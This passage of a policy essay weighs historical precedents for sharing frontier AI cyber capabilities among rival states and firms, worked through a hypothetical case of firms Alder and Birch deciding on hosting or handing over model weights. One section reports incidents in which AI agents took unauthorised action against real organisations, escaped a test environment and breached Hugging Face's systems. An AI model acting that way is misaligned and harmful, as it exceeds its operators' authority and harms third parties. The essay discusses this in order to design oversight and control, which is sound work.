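Some precedents involved a partner who was catching up. The US Army wanted British codebreaking partly to become independent of the British, and Intelsat's American founders expected Europe's technology to improve. The British and the Intelsat founders shared anyway, but they had years of advantage ahead of them and weren't competing with their partners to sell the same product to the same customers. SEMATECH's members were direct competitors, and they kept their best manufacturing processes to themselves.

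### What rivals can share at lower risk

Some cooperation gives a rival much less help than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks for states that do safety research together:

- The research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state that shares.
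- It may expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They judge joint work on verification (ways of checking claims about a system) and on common protocols to be less risky than joint infrastructure or testing. Verification can often confirm what both sides already know, such as how much computing a training run used. Testing can reveal more, because a technique that helps an evaluator find out what a model can do can equally help a developer make a better product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks.

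The most useful precedent comes from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Each country benefited if the other's weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Those two conditions apply well to AI. A warning that hackers have found a way past a common filter meets both. A new way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests meets the first, but may fail the second if explaining it reveals how the developer trains its models. None of this supports sharing the capability itself, since the Americans shared a lock for nuclear weapons but not the weapons themselves.

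### Private owners and unequal bargains

Intelligence liaison and coalition command linked states that controlled their own codebreakers and soldiers. The UKUSA rule that each country deals through a single board would do little for AI, because private companies own Claude and GPT. A treaty between Norland and Westmark would not bind the companies, Alder and Birch, until each country passed a law or signed a contract with its company.

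Creating an international body would not easily solve this. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) observes that organisations such as the United Nations are often badly suited to companies participating directly, and often strongly opposed to it. The rubber programme and SEMATECH brought companies together, but those companies were American and under one government.

Intelsat fits better than the other precedents because it separated the role of governments from that of the organisations that invested in the satellites. Forethought still counts private ownership as a difference from AI, since the American government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every launcher. Yet AT&T, the leading company of the time, did some of the most important early research and told regulators in 1960 that it wanted to build a global system. Congress created COMSAT partly to prevent an AT&T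 monopoly, and the State Department wanted the government, not a company, to lead talks with foreign states.

The US government has taken an international project away from a leading company before, but AT&T's global system was still only a plan at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell their models around the world, so displacing them would cost far more. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to the military. The American orders of June 2026 fit that expectation, although they gave the government a say over the companies' customers and did not change who owns the companies.

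The 1943 agreement between Britain and the United States is also a weaker precedent because the leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States. Britain got good terms because it could read German ciphers that the Americans couldn't. A partner government whose country has no frontier developer has no model to offer in exchange for access to one.

Forethought argues that America's allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites. Europe couldn't build a rival satellite system in the 1960s, whereas American AI relies on TSMC's chips and ASML's machines. Forethought thinks this could win allies better terms but might also slow the talks, because Europe's weak bargaining position was one reason the first Intelsat negotiations went so quickly.

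Few countries have this bargaining power. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but Portugal has nothing comparable. Withholding the machines would also hurt ASML, and Forethought accepts that the threat would weaken if the United States built its own industry or already had enough chips. Most partners can offer smaller things, such as electricity, data centres or good testing. American developers, for instance, can learn things they would want to know about their own models from the British institute's tests. Walsh's account of hierarchy, in which the weaker state accepts the stronger one's controls to get access, fits these partners better than barter does.

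### General models that soon go out of date

BRUSA could assign Japanese military codes to one ally and German ones to the other. Limits like that are hard to write for a model that can find flaws in almost any software. *Silicon Sovereigns* makes a similar point about nuclear energy, which consists of well-defined techniques that use specific materials. A treaty can list and count those materials, but it can't list everything a general model might do.

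Restricting users to software they own may work even where restricting them to certain purposes doesn't. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's members access so that they could inspect their own software, and a host could block searches of anything else. This restriction is less useful for software that everyone uses, because a search of a common mail server looks the same whether the user means to repair the server or attack it.

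Hatz also reports that a study of the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles suggested making permitted and forbidden systems technically easy to tell apart. But only safeguards distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and Amazon's researchers got past some of them within days.

Forethought expects the United States to be less willing to share AGI than satellites because the same model can also be used by an army. American arms-export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Forethought proposes limiting full access to a few trusted founders, perhaps the Five Eyes, and giving other members less. This would make sharing easier to agree on but leave out many of the countries that need protection.

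Precedents that rest on long negotiations are hard to apply to AI, because new models appear so quickly that an agreement about a named model would be obsolete before anyone ratified it. Congress authorised a global satellite system in August 1962, and the interim Intelsat agreements followed two years later. Talks on the permanent agreements opened in February 1969, and these took effect in February 1973. Anthropic released Mythos 5 nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview.

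The most useful precedent for this problem in Intelsat's history is the interim agreement, which a few governments signed quickly, leaving the hardest questions for later. But the United States promised to renegotiate because it expected its lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that a government that expects its AI lead to grow may be less willing to make the same promise.

An agreement can also last longer if its wording suits how quickly its subject changes. UKUSA covered foreign communications in general, so it still applied after the cipher machines of 1946 were replaced. The Space Station agreements divide particular laboratories, which works because the laboratories change little over decades. An AI agreement could follow UKUSA by naming a class of ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and letting a committee decide which new models have it.

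Belfield draws encouragement from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency widened these safeguards over time, and 178 countries now belong to it. But this growth took decades, while a developer may replace its best model several times in a year.

### Coalitions without a common enemy

Foch's appointment, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, BRUSA and the rubber pool all date from wars in which the members had the same enemy. Anthropic, OpenAI, and the American and European governments have no common enemy. This weakens any argument based on wartime generosity, such as Britain's equal place on the board that assigned American weapons, because much of that generosity ended with the war.

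Rivals have also shared projects in peacetime. Bucknall and colleagues mention the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion project that lets rival powers divide the cost. ITER is nine years behind schedule. Both projects also concern science in which one partner's success poses little threat to the others, so they are weak evidence about rivals in a race.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that AI itself can serve as the common enemy. It compares MIRI's proposed halt to defensive military coalitions in which rivals joined forces against an urgent threat. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, Britain and the United States fought Germany beside the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

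MIRI thinks coalitions such as the wartime Allies fit its plan better than nuclear nonproliferation does. A nonproliferation agreement keeps a weapon from spreading to new holders, while MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. MIRI also doubts that deterrence would work on people who expect limitless wealth and power from winning the race, so the members would have to make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence. Coalitions also plan for what follows the danger, as the Allies did when they planned the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods.

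The paper addresses the objection that the threat from AI may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. It predicts that the threat will become clearer with time, and suggests that people could come to see a data centre full of AI geniuses as something like a hostile country.

All of MIRI's examples are coalitions that did form, so they can't show how often a serious threat fails to unite rivals. They are also weak evidence about whether rivals would share a capability. The Western Allies supplied the Soviet Union with weapons but did not give it the atomic bomb. MIRI's comparison therefore supports an agreement to stop development together much better than an agreement to use the same model.

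Commentators disagree about whether governments see AI as a common threat. Hatz reports that many writers contrast today's disagreement about AI with the united response to the bombing of Hiroshima. Belfield answers that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will supply better evidence. *Silicon Sovereigns* says there is no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. About 400 scientists from 34 countries called for international oversight in October 2026, but they can't commit their governments to it.

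Even a shared fear may not be enough to secure an agreement if the terms look one-sided. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could easily see MacAskill's project the same way, since the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity from the start.

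### A system that exceeds its instructions

The dispute at Pristina was over whose order the soldiers should follow. AI adds the risk that the system itself will act without orders. In 2026 several organisations reported that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators authorised.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found such behaviour in a cyber exercise in July. Its *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no evidence that it caused harm. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped their test environment the same month and breached Hugging Face's systems, after OpenAI had missed several warning signs. Kumari's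 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes further incidents at Anthropic and Meta, with different models and different technical failures.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters and left internet access open, so these incidents don't show how often such behaviour would happen in ordinary use. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled what the agents did. But trusted partners often ask for a model without its usual safeguards, and AISI warns that harm may arise in such privileged settings. Checking that a partner is trustworthy doesn't establish that the model will stay within the partner's instructions.

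This difference weakens the dual-key analogy most. Thor's two keys prevented an unauthorised launch, but an agent can exceed its task after both parties have approved the start. The parties also need a way to stop it, and stopping it should probably be easier than starting it. Responsibility is also harder to assign. A battalion's colonel answers for his soldiers, but it is not obvious who answers for an agent that one company trained, another hosted and a foreign ministry instructed.

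Nuclear power and aviation are better analogies here than military alliances. Hatz describes proposals to copy how those industries report and investigate accidents, with developers deciding in advance which events they must report. Such a rule applies whether or not anyone intended the harm, so it suits AI systems, which can cause harm nobody ordered.

### Alder and Birch reach a decision

Alder and Birch still have to choose whether Alder will host the model or give Birch the weights. If Alder hosts the model only on its own machines, there are 60 places for searches. If it gives Birch the weights, Birch's machines add 40. The four parties have asked for 150 places in total. Suppose they agree to divide the available places in proportion to their requests.

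| Party | Request | Alder hosts (60 places) | Birch has the weights and keeps to the shares (100 places) | Birch has the weights and keeps its 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | 12 | 20 | 16.4 |
| Birch | 40 | 16 | 26.7 | 40 |
| Norland's cyber agency | 50 | 20 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Westmark's cyber agency | 30 | 12 | 20 | 16.4 |

Once Birch has the weights, nobody can make it give up places on its own machines. But even if Birch breaks the agreement and keeps all 40 places, every other party gets more searches than it would under hosted access. A broken allocation rule is therefore a small part of what Alder risks, and the rules about use and exit matter more.

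| Borrowed rule | While Alder hosts the model | After Birch has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party rule | Alder can refuse an outsider's account | Birch can serve anyone |
| Limits on targets, like national caveats | Alder can block searches of software the user doesn't own | Alder has only Birch's promise |
| Dual key | A search starts only if both approve | Birch can search alone |
| Emergency stop | Alder can halt any search, or give others a switch | Only Birch can halt searches on its machines |
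| Ban on training with the answers | Alder can look for suspicious use, with some success | Birch can collect answers unseen |

Alder could compromise by sending its own staff to run the model in Birch's data centre. That would gain the 40 places and keep the rules in force for a while, but it would put a copy of the weights in a building its competitor owns.

Birch's discovery of a flaw in the mail server tests the third-party rule. Intelligence services restrict onward sharing mainly to protect a source, but a report of the flaw needn't reveal how Alder's model works. Norland's intelligence service wants to keep the flaw as a weapon instead. UKUSA's stricter version of the rule required both sides' consent, so under it Norland could leave Westmark's ministries exposed indefinitely by refusing. The parties would do better to reverse the default, so that Birch warns the manufacturer after,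 say, seven days unless every party agrees to wait.

Alder can enforce that delay while it hosts the model, because it sees what Birch finds. If Birch has its own copy, it can warn the manufacturer at once, keep quiet, or use the flaw itself, and Alder may never know.

After giving Birch a copy of its model, Alder could still refuse to supply the next version. Intelligence allies have the same leverage over each other. Rapid progress makes this threat stronger. But the threat stops working if Birch uses the copy to build a good model of its own.

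If Norland orders Alder to stop serving foreigners, Birch and Westmark lose hosted access the same day, unless Norland itself has signed a promise to give notice. They keep the lists of flaws they already have. If Birch holds the weights, it can keep using the model, and Westmark's government can order it to search the hospitals' software first. Giving Birch the weights is therefore the best protection Westmark could get, but it means Alder loses control of the model.

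Norland will see this too, and its legal power is strongest at that point, because sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a query. It will probably refuse permission. Alder will then most likely host the model on its own 60 places, Birch will use its 40 for something else, and Westmark will have to bargain with Norland for a notice period.
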